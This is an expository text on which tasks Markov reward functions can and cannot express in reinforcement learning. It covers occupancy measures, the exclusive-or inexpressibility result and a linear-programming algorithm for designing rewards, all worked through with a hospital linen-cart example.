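# Which tasks can a Markov reward function express?

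## Rewards, policies and three ways to state a task

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns to act from numerical rewards. At each step the agent observes its situation, picks an action and receives a reward, and it gradually adjusts its behavior to maximize the total. The designer specifies the task by choosing the rewards. A chess program might get +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and a robot in a maze might get −1 for every step until it escapes, which encourages it to escape quickly.

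Most designers use a *Markov reward*, a number that depends only on the current step (where the agent is, what it does and where it ends up). Efficient, well-understood algorithms exist for such rewards. But some tasks have no Markov reward that expresses them, and identifying those tasks requires a precise account of what a reward does and what a task is.

### The Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent's situation. For example, a hospital cart carries clean linen from a store to a ward and brings used linen back. The store and the ward are the *states*. In each state the cart has two *actions*, taking the lift or taking the ramp, and either one brings it to the other state one step later. *Transition probabilities* give the probability that an action leads to each possible next state. The cart's moves are certain, but the outcome of an action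 can also be random, as with the can-collecting robot that Sutton and Barto (2018) describe in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. After a spell of searching, the robot's battery stays high with some probability and otherwise drops to low. The states, actions, transition probabilities and start state (here the store) make up the *environment*. A reward and a discount factor complete the decision process.

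Sutton and Barto treat the Markov property as a restriction on the state, which must contain everything about the past that makes a difference for the future. The cart's location meets that condition because it is all one needs to predict where the cart can go next. The location may still be too little to judge whether the cart has done its job well, and many of the tasks that no Markov reward captures arise because the state is enough for prediction but not for judging success.

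A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. It is *stationary* if it depends only on the current state and *deterministic* if it involves no randomness. The cart has four stationary deterministic policies: lift out and ramp back, ramp both ways, lift both ways, and ramp out and lift back. A stochastic policy assigns probabilities to the actions, such as an equal chance of taking the lift or the ramp at the store.

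Suppose the hospital pays the cart 1 for taking the lift out of the store, because that is quick, and 2 for taking the ramp back from the ward, because that keeps used linen out of a lift that patients ride in. Everything else earns 0. The *return* of a trajectory, meaning a sequence of states and actions, is the sum of its rewards with later ones scaled down:

G = R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + …

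The *discount factor* γ is a number from 0 up to 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 percent of an immediate one. If γ is below 1, the discounted sum stays finite even though the cart never stops. A constant reward of 1 adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9. The *start-state value* V(π) is the expected return of policy π from the start state. For lift out and ramp back, the rewards are 1, 2, 1, 2, …, so V = 1 + 1.8 + 0.81 + 1.458 + … = 14.74.

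### Occupancy measures and the linear value formula

One can reach the same number without following the cart through time, and much of the theory of what rewards can express uses this other route. Count how often the policy takes each action in each state, and give less weight to later visits. The resulting list of numbers is the policy's *occupancy measure*:

ρ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), with t running over 0, 1, 2, …

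The cart is at the store on steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, so its discounted visits there come to 1 + 0.81 + 0.6561 + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26. It reaches the ward one step later each time, which gives 0.9 × 5.26 = 4.74. The two figures add up to 10, which is 1/(1 − γ). *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that the entries of any occupancy measure have this sum. Some authors divide by it so that the entries sum to 1, as in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025). This doesn't change how policies compare.

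The value formula follows in three steps:

V(π) = Σₜ γᵗ E[R(sₜ, aₜ)]

= Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ,ₐ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) R(s, a)

= Σₛ,ₐ R(s, a) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) = R · ρ(π)

The first line takes the expectation of each step separately, the second writes that expectation out, and the third swaps the order of the two sums, which is valid because discounting makes the series converge absolutely. The dot product multiplies the reward for each state-action pair by the discounted visits to that pair and adds the results. For the cart, 1 × 5.26 + 2 × 4.74 = 14.74, as before. If the reward also depends on the next state, we first average it over the possible next states, and the formula still holds.

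The table lists the occupancy measure of all four deterministic policies and their values under two rewards. Reward A is the one above. Reward B gives 1 for taking the lift out and 1 for taking the ramp back.

| Policy | Store, lift | Store, ramp | Ward, lift | Ward, ramp | Value, reward A | Value, reward B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift out, ramp back | 5.26 | 0 | 0 | 4.74 | 14.74 | 10 |
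| Ramp both ways | 0 | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 | 9.47 | 4.74 |
| Lift both ways | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 | 0 | 5.26 | 5.26 |
| Ramp out, lift back | 0 | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formula can be read geometrically. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) state in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that the occupancy measures of all stationary policies form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces, and that this polytope is the convex hull of the deterministic policies' occupancy measures. Its dimension is at most the number of states times one less than the number of actions. For the cart, this bound is 2 × 1 = 2, and the polytope is a rectangle. One side runs from "always ramp" to "always lift" at the store, an adjacent side does the same at the ward, and the four deterministic policies are at the corners. A Markov reward picks out a direction across the rectangle and can rank policies only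 by their value, which measures how far their points lie in that direction.

### The reward hypothesis, Alice and Bob

Interest in the limits of reward goes back to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, the claim that any goal or purpose amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single number received over time. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that if this is true, and if intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, as John McCarthy held, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence.

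As stated, the hypothesis is too loose to prove or refute, because "goals and purposes" has no definition. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) supplied one through a thought experiment in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. Alice, a designer, has a task in mind, and Bob, a learning agent, maximizes whatever reward he gets. Alice therefore has to translate her task into a reward function that will lead Bob to carry it out. In a shorter account with the same title on DeepMind's website, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) let her start from something as informal as "balance this pole" or "reach any of the winning configurations of a chess board".

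The story separates what a task is from how one conveys it to a learner, two questions that people in the field often conflate. Abel and colleagues propose that reward is only a way to convey a task. If the task were the reward function itself, every task would trivially have a reward, and there would be nothing to investigate. Because Alice's task exists independently of any reward, one can ask whether a reward for it exists.

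A proof also requires tasks to have a definite form, which an English sentence lacks. Abel and colleagues offer three forms. In each case, a reward *expresses* (or realizes) the task in a given environment if the start-state values of policies, or the returns of trajectories, satisfy every comparison in the task.

### Sets of acceptable policies

The simplest way to state a task is to divide behavior into good and bad. A *set of acceptable policies*, or SOAP, is any non-empty set of deterministic policies; all other deterministic policies count as bad. For example, the task "Used linen never goes in the lift" has two acceptable policies, which are to take the lift out and the ramp back, or to take the ramp both ways.

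Abel and colleagues distinguish two standards for expressing it. Write g and g′ for any two good policies and b for any bad one.

- Equal version: V(g) = V(g′) > V(b). All good policies are optimal and tie exactly.
- Range version: V(g) > V(b). Good policies may differ in value, so long as each of them beats every bad one.

A reward of 1 for the ramp back and 0 for everything else meets the equal version of the linen rule, because both acceptable policies are worth 4.74 and the other two are worth 0. Reward A meets only the range version, because the acceptable policies are worth 14.74 and 9.47 and the other two are worth 5.26 and 0. Abel and colleagues also state the range version with a tolerance ε, where every acceptable policy comes within ε of the best value and every other policy falls further below it. For reward A the tolerance is 5.26.

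Any reward that meets the equal version also meets the range version, with ε = 0. Abel and colleagues prove that the converse is false, and their counterexample can be applied to the cart. If the rule is "do not take the ramp on both legs", three policies are acceptable. A reward of 1 for each use of the lift gives them values of 10, 5.26 and 4.74, against 0 for taking the ramp both ways, so the range version holds. No reward can meet the equal version, because if the three policies tie, switching from lift to ramp makes no difference to the value at either the store or the ward, and the forbidden policy ties with them.

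The equal version suits Alice if she is indifferent among the acceptable policies, but the range version is enough if she only wants to rule out certain behavior. Abel and colleagues treat the equal version as canonical, mainly because it is a special case of the policy ordering.

### Policy orderings

A *policy ordering* is a partial ranking of the deterministic policies. It consists of statements that one policy is better than, worse than or exactly as good as another, and the reward has to reproduce each of them:

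- if the task ranks π₁ above π₂, then V(π₁) > V(π₂);
- if the task declares π₁ and π₂ equal, then V(π₁) = V(π₂).

Because the ranking is partial, Alice may leave any pair out, and the reward is then free to order that pair either way.

The hospital could well have such an ordering in mind. The best policy is lift out and ramp back. Next comes ramp both ways, which is slow but hygienic. Lift both ways is worse because used linen travels with patients, and ramp out and lift back is worst because it is slow on the clean leg and unhygienic on the other. Reward A expresses this whole ordering. Abel and colleagues motivate the idea with a well-known toy problem, a four-by-three grid with a wall, a goal and a fire. "Reach the goal as fast as possible" identifies the best behavior there, but it does not distinguish an agent that walks straight into the fire from one that never leaves the start. Most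 people would regard the first as much worse.

### Trajectory orderings

Alice may also care about particular runs instead of general rules of conduct. A *trajectory ordering* is a partial ranking of sequences of N state-action pairs, all beginning at the start state. The reward has to order their N-step returns,

G(τ) = R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + … + γᴺ⁻¹ R(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) (with n = N),

in the same way, so that G(τ₁) > G(τ₂) whenever the task ranks τ₁ above τ₂, and G(τ₁) = G(τ₂) whenever it declares them equal. A customer's instructions to a courier have this form: bring the parcel to my door within half an hour, or failing that leave it at the corner shop within twenty minutes. For one round trip of the cart, N is 2 and there are four sequences. Under reward A, lift then ramp returns 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 and ramp then ramp returns 1.8.

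Trajectory orderings can express preferences that policy orderings cannot. With N = 4, or two round trips, the cart has sixteen possible sequences, but its four deterministic policies produce only four of them. An instruction such as "take the lift out on the first trip and the ramp out on the second" concerns sequences that no stationary deterministic policy generates. However, a trajectory ordering compares individual finished runs, not gambles over them, so it does not determine whether a policy that usually produces a good run and occasionally a terrible one is better than a policy that is reliably mediocre.

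All three forms describe goals in terms of behavior, which Bowling and colleagues see as a drawback. If the goal is already a policy, there seems to be little left for intelligence to do except carry it out. They prefer to start from preferences over histories, which Alice can hold before she knows anything about the environment. Their objection is reasonable when task lists are used to instruct an agent in practice, because a designer who could write down the acceptable policies would seldom need a learner. It is weaker when task lists are used to test which distinctions a reward function can express, because the test needs a complete description of those distinctions, whether or not a real designer would ever write it out.

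### What the definitions hold fixed

Results about expressivity depend on what Alice may change. Abel and colleagues give her a finite environment whose states she cannot redesign. This restriction matters because the choice of states determines whether a reward is Markov. If the cart's state included the route of its previous trip as well as its location, a reward could depend on that route and still be Markov. Under the two-state description, the same reward would depend on history and so would not be Markov.

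Authors differ over which policies they compare. Abel and colleagues compare only deterministic ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, rank all stationary policies, including those that randomize, and so do Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. Both groups also use total rankings, which compare every pair of policies. Their setting can express tasks that cannot be stated with deterministic policies, such as "split the outward trips evenly between lift and ramp". Negative results about deterministic policies carry over to this setting, because a reward that puts two corners of the rectangle in the wrong order still does so when the interior is included, but positive results may not.

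Abel and colleagues treat the discount factor γ as part of the environment, whereas Subramani and colleagues treat it as part of the objective, so the designer can choose it along with the reward. The choice of γ can change what a reward expresses. Suppose the cart gets a reward of 1 for taking the lift out and 1.05 for taking the ramp back. At γ = 0.9, taking the lift both ways is worth more than taking the ramp both ways, because the reward for the outward leg comes first and is discounted less. At γ = 0.99, taking the ramp both ways is worth more.

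Using the value at a single start state still allows for a random starting point. Abel and colleagues note that a designer can add an artificial start state from which every action leads to the desired mixture of states. A stricter condition would require every comparison to hold from every state, but they set it aside for simplicity.

Finally, the definitions ignore how fast Bob learns. In practice, rewards both define the task and guide the agent toward a solution. Sutton and Barto warn against confusing the two. For example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. Expressivity concerns only whether a reward defines the task, so a reward can express a task perfectly while giving so little guidance that no algorithm learns from it in reasonable time.

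### Why rank more than the best policy

A task that specifies only one desired policy is easy to express. Skalse and Abate observe that for any stationary deterministic policy, some Markov reward makes it optimal. One such reward is 1 whenever the agent takes the action the desired policy would take in that state, and 0 otherwise. The desired policy then achieves the maximum return of 1/(1 − γ), and any policy that deviates from it in a state it visits achieves less.

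Reward B is this recipe applied to lift out and ramp back. The recipe leaves the ranking below the best policy open, and the table shows that rewards A and B have the same best policy but different second-best ones. Under reward A, the second-best policy is ramp both ways, as the hospital wants. Under reward B, it is lift both ways, which puts used linen among the patients. This difference would not matter if training always found the best policy, but Skalse and Abate argue that in complex environments it usually does not. In robotics, for example, they note that finding a globally optimal policy is typically infeasible. The agent then ends up with a policy below the best, so the reward must also rank those policies correctly. Subramani and colleagues give the same reason for studying orderings.

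The argument supports caring about more than the optimal policy, but it does not quite support a total ranking. Even in the small grid with the fire, the agent chooses among four moves in each of nine cells, so there are 4⁹ = 262,144 deterministic policies. Nobody has a considered opinion about every pair, and training will visit only a fraction of the policies. A reward does no harm by misordering two policies that no learning algorithm would ever produce. A proof that a reward fails to match a total ranking therefore matters most when the mismatch involves policies that an agent might plausibly settle on. With the partial orderings of Abel and colleagues, one can list only the comparisons that matter.

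### Reward as a language for preferences

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe these ideas in terms from linguistics. Syntax concerns the form of expressions and the rules for combining them, and semantics concerns their meaning. On their account, a reward function is syntax. A single reward of 7 has no meaning by itself, and neither does a single value of 4.3. Rewards combine into values by discounting over time and averaging over chance, and those values rank policies. The meaning of a reward function is this ranking, which is a preference over ways of behaving.

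Two rewards can therefore have different numbers and still rank the policies the same way. Take reward A, add 9 to both rewards at the store and subtract 10 from both rewards at the ward. Each policy gains 9 × 5.26 and loses 10 × 4.74, which cancel exactly, so all four values stay the same. This is an example of potential-based shaping, a technique for adding intermediate rewards without changing the optimal behavior. Abel and Ho cite it as an operation that changes the form of a goal but preserves its meaning. In the cart's environment, the ranking depends on only two numbers: how much the lift's reward exceeds the ramp's at the store, and how much the ramp's reward exceeds the lift's at the ward. Multiplying both numbers by the same positive factor doesn't change the ranking either. Karwowski and colleagues give the general rule that two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only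 if they point in the same direction after projecting out the parts that make no difference between policies.

The linguistic view also explains why designers stay with Markov rewards although other goal languages exist. Languages differ in convenience as well as in what they can express, and Markov rewards are very convenient because they allow dynamic programming, the step-by-step computation of values that many planning and learning algorithms use. Abel and Ho overstate the known limits on what Markov rewards can express. In their informal version of the 2021 theorem, every finite environment has some set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward expresses. An environment with a single state is a counterexample, because a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the others expresses any such set. Abel and colleagues proved in 2021 that inexpressible tasks of all three forms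 exist in some environments, and the cart's two states are enough to produce one.

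## Why some sets and orderings of policies cannot be expressed

A reward function can make any single policy optimal by giving 1 for the policy's action in each state and 0 for every other action. The same method extends to sets of policies defined by a non-empty list of permitted actions for each state. Skalse and Abate give a reward of 0 for permitted actions and −1 for all others, which makes every policy that takes only permitted actions optimal. Using 0 and −1 instead of 1 and 0 lowers every value by 1/(1 − γ), so it does not change how policies compare.

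They also prove the converse, that optimal policies always form a set of this kind. An action is optimal in a state if taking it and acting optimally afterwards gives the highest return available there. Those returns are the same for every optimal policy, so whether an action is optimal in one state doesn't depend on which optimal action the agent takes in another. The optimal set therefore contains every policy that takes only optimal actions in each state.

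### States the agent never reaches

These results need one qualification. When values count only from the start state, a reward can make a policy uniquely optimal only if that policy reaches every state that offers a choice. Suppose the hospital has a cellar, with its own lift and ramp, that the cart never enters on its rounds. The recipe rewards the right action in the cellar, so a cart placed there would learn to take it. But a policy with the wrong action in the cellar gets the same total reward starting from the store. The desired policy is therefore optimal, but tied with every policy that differs from it only in the cellar.

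In one of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples, the only acceptable policy takes action 2 in the start state and action 1 in a second state. An agent that follows this policy never reaches the second state, so no reward function can give it a higher value than the policy that takes action 2 in both states.

It is doubtful that this is a weakness of reward, because the two policies have the same occupancy measure and produce the same experience, so any goal stated in terms of experience would treat them alike. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, calls such tasks inconsistent and excludes them. Bowling and colleagues call this the steady-state type of failure and attribute it to a preference between policies that produce identical histories, which their account of goals rules out. Alice might still care about the cellar because a porter could leave the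 cart there one day, but then her environment omits something that can happen. If she gives the cellar even a tiny probability of being the starting point, the two policies have different values and the recipe separates them.

### The exclusive-or task

A more serious failure occurs in environments where the agent visits every state. Suppose that, to prevent infection, the hospital requires clean and used linen to take different routes. Two policies are acceptable: taking the lift out and the ramp back, or taking the ramp out and the lift back. Taking the lift both ways or the ramp both ways is forbidden.

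Abel and colleagues use a task with this structure, in which an agent with two states and two actions has to take a different action in each state. They compare it to XOR, the logical "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. The menu rule already excludes the equal version, in which the acceptable policies tie for the best value. If both acceptable policies are optimal, both routes are optimal at the store and at the ward, so the forbidden policies are optimal too. Ruling out the range version, in which acceptable policies only have to beat forbidden ones, takes a slightly longer argument.

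The cart changes places at every step whichever route it takes, so every policy makes the same discounted visits to the store and to the ward. Write 1 for the lift and 2 for the ramp, with the outward route first, so that ρ₁₂ is the occupancy measure of lift out and ramp back. In the earlier table of occupancy measures, the rows of the two forbidden policies add up to (5.26, 5.26, 4.74, 4.74), and so do the rows of the two acceptable ones. Hence ρ₁₁ + ρ₂₂ = ρ₁₂ + ρ₂₁. Value is linear in the occupancy measure, so for every Markov reward

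V₁₁ + V₂₂ = V₁₂ + V₂₁.

If both acceptable policies have higher value than both forbidden ones, then V₁₂ > V₁₁ and V₂₁ > V₂₂, which makes the right-hand side of the identity larger than the left. This is a contradiction, so no Markov reward expresses the task. The same identity holds in any two-state environment where the action does not affect the next state.

### Any transitions and any discount factor

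When actions do affect where the agent goes, the occupancy measures no longer add up as simply, but an argument based on policy improvement covers that case too.

Suppose some reward function gives every acceptable policy a higher start-state value than every unacceptable one, and consider an acceptable policy that is not optimal in every state. By the policy improvement theorem, there is a state where some change of action raises the value and lowers it in no other state. The start-state value does not fall, so the new policy is also acceptable. Repeating this step produces a chain of acceptable policies. No policy can recur and there are finitely many, so the chain ends at one that is optimal in every state.

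Chains that start from two acceptable policies may end at different optimal policies. By the menu rule, we can turn one optimal policy into the other by changing the action in one state at a time, and every policy along the way is optimal and therefore acceptable. So any two acceptable policies are connected by single-state changes that stay within the acceptable set.

The separate-routes task fails this condition. Its two acceptable policies differ at both the store and the ward, and changing either one in a single place gives a forbidden policy. The argument does not depend on how the cart moves or on γ, so redesigning the transitions or choosing a different discount factor would not help the hospital. Abel and colleagues state this as Proposition 4.2. Their proof only asserts that exclusive-or is inexpressible for all transitions and discount factors, but the linking argument, which they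 use elsewhere to justify their reward-design algorithm, supplies the missing justification.

Being linked is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose the cart makes a round of three stops, with a lift and an outdoor ramp at each. Once the cart has used a ramp, the hospital bars it from the lifts until the next round. Four policies comply: lift-lift-lift, lift-lift-ramp, lift-ramp-ramp and ramp-ramp-ramp. Each differs from the next at only one stop, so they are linked. But lift-lift-lift and ramp-ramp-ramp together use each route once at every stop, and so do the forbidden policies lift-ramp-lift and ramp-lift-ramp. The two pairs therefore have the same total value under any Markov reward, so the two acceptable policies cannot both have a higher value than the two forbidden ones.

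### The geometric reading

These impossibility results share a geometric explanation. A Markov reward ranks policies by a linear function of the occupancy measure, so a threshold on the value cuts the polytope of occupancy measures along a flat surface. For the cart, the polytope is a rectangle and the cut is a straight line. The range version of a task requires a cut that separates all the good policies from all the bad ones.

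Miura shows that a reward and a threshold can separate good from bad policies if and only if the convex hull of the good occupancy measures, meaning the set of all their weighted averages, shares no point with the convex hull of the bad ones. In the separate-routes task, the acceptable policies are at two opposite corners of the rectangle and the forbidden policies are at the other two. The two hulls are the diagonals, which cross at the center, so no reward and threshold can separate these policies. The center is the occupancy measure of a cart that picks its route by a fair coin flip at each end.

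The same conflict can arise when the four policies don't form a rectangle. Suppose a gate closes the ramp half of the time, so a cart that tries it has an even chance of staying where it is. At γ = 0.9, lift out and ramp back now makes 3.79 discounted visits to the store and 6.21 to the ward, because the cart is often held at the ward. The four policies form an irregular four-sided figure, but the forbidden ones are still at opposite corners. A weighted average of 34 percent lift both ways and 66 percent ramp both ways has the same occupancy measure as one of 48 percent lift out and ramp back and 52 percent ramp out and lift back. The same weighted averages of the policies' values must therefore be equal, which is impossible if both acceptable policies have higher values than both forbidden ones.

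The equal version is stricter, because the good policies must all tie for the highest value. They must be exactly the corners of one face of the polytope. For the rectangle, that face is a single corner, one side or the whole rectangle. The table sorts all fifteen non-empty sets of the cart's policies, using the original ramp, which never closes.

| Acceptable policies | Number of such sets | Equal version | Range version |
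|---|---|---|---|
| One policy | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Two that differ in one place | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Two that differ in both places | 2 | No | No |
| Three policies | 4 | No | Yes |
| All four | 1 | Yes | Yes |

The sets of three policies account for the difference between the versions, which Abel and colleagues state as Proposition 3.1. A straight line can separate the one forbidden corner from the other three, as with the rule against taking the ramp on both legs, but no face of the rectangle has exactly three corners.

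### Orderings

A policy ordering contains more comparisons than a set does, so it can fail in more ways. The cart's four policies have 24 strict rankings from best to worst. A Markov reward can produce only eight of them, those in which the best and worst policies differ on both legs. Let x be the gain in value from switching the outward leg from ramp to lift, and y the gain from switching the return leg from lift to ramp. If the policy of ramp out and lift back is worth 0, the other three are worth x, y and x + y. When both gains are positive, x + y is the best and 0 is the worst, so only the order of x and y can vary. The other combinations of signs work the same way, so each of the four combinations allows two rankings, for a total of eight.

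The other sixteen rankings all contain a reversal. For example, a hospital might rank lift out and ramp back first, then ramp both ways, then ramp out and lift back, and lift both ways last. This hospital prefers to send clean linen out by the lift when used linen returns by the ramp, but by the ramp when used linen returns by the lift. No Markov reward can reproduce this reversal, because x is the same number in both cases.

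A Markov reward function can sometimes express such reversals, because in many environments an action's value depends on where it takes the agent. Driving to the ward is worth more if the cart will unload when it gets there. With the gate on the ramp, opposite sides of the figure are no longer parallel, and the number of expressible rankings rises from eight to twelve. However, no environment allows the choice among *optimal* actions in one state to depend on which optimal action the agent takes in another.

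Abel and colleagues' intuition is that policies with nearly identical behavior are unlikely to be at opposite ends of an expressible ordering. This is a fair guide if "behavior" means the occupancy measure, but it is misleading if similarity is judged by counting the states in which two policies differ, because a single wrong action at the start can separate the best policy from the worst.

### Always moving in the same direction

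A larger example is a robot on a grid whose state is its position (x, y). The task is to always move in the same direction, so four policies are acceptable: always left, always right, always up and always down. Abel and colleagues report that no Markov reward function gives these four policies higher value than all others.

Skalse and Abate explain the failure with the menu rule. If always left and always up are both optimal, then so is any policy that goes left in some cells and up in the rest. These mixed policies are not on the list, so the equal version cannot be expressed. The linking argument rules out the range version too, because always left and always up differ in every cell, and changing the action in one cell of either gives a policy that is not on the list.

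Skalse and Abate also show that no Markov reward makes it uniquely optimal to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. The occupancy measure of this mixed policy is the average of those of the three pure policies. Its value is therefore the average of their values, so at least one pure policy does at least as well. This example needs only one state, but it lies outside the framework of Abel and colleagues, whose tasks concern deterministic policies.

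### How far the theorem reaches

The main negative result of Abel and colleagues, Theorem 4.1, is that each of the three forms of task includes a task that no Markov reward function can express in some environment. The exclusive-or example proves all three parts. It is a set of acceptable policies, every such set is also a policy ordering with two ranks, and a similar construction works for two-step trajectories.

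Abel and Ho's broader version, which covers every finite environment, fails when there is only one state, but it holds whenever two or more states offer a choice. In that case, one can pick two such states, fix the actions everywhere else, and accept only the two policies that take opposite actions in the chosen states. This task is inexpressible whatever the transitions, because the two policies are not linked. If only one state offers a choice and the agent reaches it, the reward for each action there sets the value of one policy without affecting the others, so every set and every ordering of deterministic policies is expressible.

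So nearly every environment of practical interest has inexpressible tasks. To estimate how common they are within an environment, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states, three actions and γ = 0.95, and used a linear program to check whether a reward function could express each set. In almost every setting, some sets were inexpressible. The share of expressible sets was higher for the range version than for the equal version, and it fell markedly as the policies within a set became more different from each other.

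The linking condition explains that last trend. Four states and three actions allow 81 deterministic policies, which form 3,240 pairs. Only 324 of those pairs differ in a single state, so at most a tenth of the tasks with two acceptable policies are expressible. Designers don't choose their tasks at random, though, so these figures don't show how often a real task cannot be expressed.

### Are these tasks contrived?

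Many ordinary rules have the structure of exclusive-or, because they require consistency but leave open which option to follow consistently. Examples are rules to keep clean and used linen apart, to keep to one side of the corridor, whichever side it is, and to label all the shelves in one language. Under each rule, several policies are acceptable but mixtures of them are not.

A stronger form of the objection is that Alice can avoid the problem. If she doesn't mind which linen gets the lift, she can pick one acceptable policy and reward that. A reward function can make any policy the only optimal one if the policy visits every state that offers a choice, so she loses nothing as long as Bob learns it perfectly. This limits the practical importance of the result for sets of acceptable policies.

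The workaround has a drawback when learning is imperfect. The cart's best and worst policies must differ in both places, so a reward that makes taking the lift out and the ramp back the unique best policy must make taking the ramp out and the lift back the worst. Reward A from the previous section gives these two policies 14.74 and 0, and the two policies that break the infection rule get 9.47 and 5.26. If the agent falls short of the optimum, the reward therefore steers it toward the forbidden policies and away from the other acceptable one. Alice also has to choose the convention herself, although Bob might have discovered that one convention is easier to follow than the other.

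Another objection is that the problem comes from the choice of state. If the ward's state recorded how the cart had arrived, the hospital could give a reward of 1 for each return by the other route. Bowling and colleagues, who call this the entailment type of failure, agree that a richer state resolves it. Under one of their axioms, adding the same first step to two possible futures can weaken the preference between them but not reverse it. They trace the failure to preferences that break this axiom. The infection rule reverses the preference because returning by the ramp is right if the cart arrived by the lift and wrong if it arrived by the ramp.

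This diagnosis is correct, but the limitation remains. The cart's location is enough for prediction and even for specifying the task, since each acceptable policy just chooses a route for each location. Nothing in the environment or the list of acceptable policies shows that the reward must depend on the last trip. Alice finds that out only by checking whether a reward exists, and the remedy enlarges Bob's problem, in this case from two states and four deterministic policies to three states and eight.

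## Algorithms that build a reward or show that none exists

Finding a conflict by hand is practical for a cart with four policies but not for a robot with thousands. Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that works for any finite environment and any of the three forms of task. They prove that it runs in polynomial time and either returns a reward that expresses the task or correctly reports that none exists (Theorem 4.3 and Corollary 4.4).

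### The linear program

The algorithm uses linear programming, which maximizes a linear quantity subject to linear equations and inequalities. This method applies because a policy's value is R · ρ(π) and the environment fixes the occupancy measure ρ(π). The only unknowns are therefore the entries of R, and each comparison in the task is a linear condition on them. For a policy ordering, the algorithm has four steps.

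1. Compute the occupancy measure of every policy in the task. For a deterministic policy, the discounted visits x(s) solve one equation per state: x(s′) = γ Σₛ P(s′ | s, π(s)) x(s), plus 1 if s′ is the start state.
2. Turn each comparison into a constraint. If the task ranks π₁ above π₂, require R · (ρ(π₁) − ρ(π₂)) ≥ ε. If it declares them equal, require R · (ρ(π₁) − ρ(π₂)) = 0.
3. Find the R that satisfies all the constraints with the largest possible ε.
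4. If ε is positive, return R. Otherwise, report that no reward exists.

The margin ε is necessary because a linear program cannot contain strict inequalities, and a reward of 0 everywhere would satisfy the non-strict ones. Rewards also need bounds, such as −1 and 1, which the published pseudocode omits. Without bounds, ε has no maximum, because doubling every reward doubles every difference in value. The bounds don't rule out any task, because we can scale down any reward that works until it fits within them.

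For a trajectory ordering, discounted counts along each sequence replace occupancy measures. For example, the sequence "lift then ramp" has a count of 1 for the lift at the store and 0.9 for the ramp at the ward, and its return is the dot product of R with these counts. The printed constraint for this case has its inequality reversed, but the program is otherwise the same.

The hospital's ordering of the cart's four policies makes a small example. Let p be the amount by which the lift's reward exceeds the ramp's at the store, and q the amount by which the ramp's reward exceeds the lift's at the ward. With 5.26 discounted visits to the store and 4.74 to the ward, the constraints are:

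- lift out and ramp back above ramp both ways: 5.26p ≥ ε
- ramp both ways above lift both ways: 4.74q − 5.26p ≥ ε
- lift both ways above ramp out and lift back: 5.26p ≥ ε

With rewards between −1 and 1, p and q can each be at most 2. Raising q only helps, so q = 2. Raising p loosens two constraints and tightens the other, so the best p satisfies 5.26p = 9.47 − 5.26p. This gives p = 0.9 and ε = 4.74. One reward with these differences gives the lift 0.45 and the ramp −0.45 at the store, and the ramp 1 and the lift −1 at the ward. The four policies are worth 7.11, 2.37, −2.37 and −7.11, which are evenly spaced. Reward A expresses the same ordering, but its smallest gap is 4.21.

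For the separate-routes rule, the constraints include 4.74q ≥ ε and −4.74q ≥ ε. Adding them gives 0 ≥ 2ε, so the largest possible ε is 0 and the algorithm reports failure.

### Why the fringe is enough

A set of acceptable policies demands that every acceptable policy beat every other deterministic policy. In the four-by-three grid with the fire, which has 262,144 deterministic policies, a task with two acceptable policies therefore demands more than half a million comparisons. Abel and colleagues avoid most of them by comparing acceptable policies only with the *fringe*, the unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable policy in exactly one state. Each policy in the grid has 9 × 3 = 27 such neighbors, so the fringe has at most 54 members. In general, its size is at most |S|(|A| − 1) times the number of acceptable policies. (The published bound leaves out the number of states, which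 does not affect the theorem.)

To see why the fringe suffices, suppose a reward gives every acceptable policy a higher start-state value than every fringe policy. As in the linking argument, we can improve any acceptable policy one state at a time, never lowering the start-state value, until we reach a policy π* that is optimal in every state. A step out of the acceptable set would lead to a fringe policy whose start-state value is at least that of the acceptable policy before it. This contradicts the constraints, so π* must be acceptable.

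Any unacceptable policy b can be improved in the same way. If the resulting optimal policy is not π*, its actions can be switched to those of π* one state at a time. Each policy along the way is also optimal, because any combination of two optimal policies' actions is optimal. The value therefore never falls on the path from b to π*. The path starts outside the acceptable set and ends inside it, so the last policy f before it first enters the set is on the fringe. Hence V(b) ≤ V(f) < V(g) for every acceptable policy g, as the task requires.

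The original proof omits the stretch between optimal policies, which matters when several policies tie for the best value. Conversely, the program never excludes a reward that works, because the task requires every fringe comparison.

The published pseudocode also requires all acceptable policies to have equal value, so it solves the equal version. An algorithm for the range version drops that requirement and compares every acceptable policy with every fringe policy. Abel and Ho now define expression using only the range version.

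If every policy reaches every state, the equal version can also be decided by counting the different actions that acceptable policies take in each state and multiplying the counts. Skalse and Abate's description of optimal sets implies that a reward exists if and only if the product equals the number of acceptable policies. For the separate-routes rule, the product is 2 × 2 = 4 but only two policies are acceptable, so no reward exists.

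### What polynomial time is measured against

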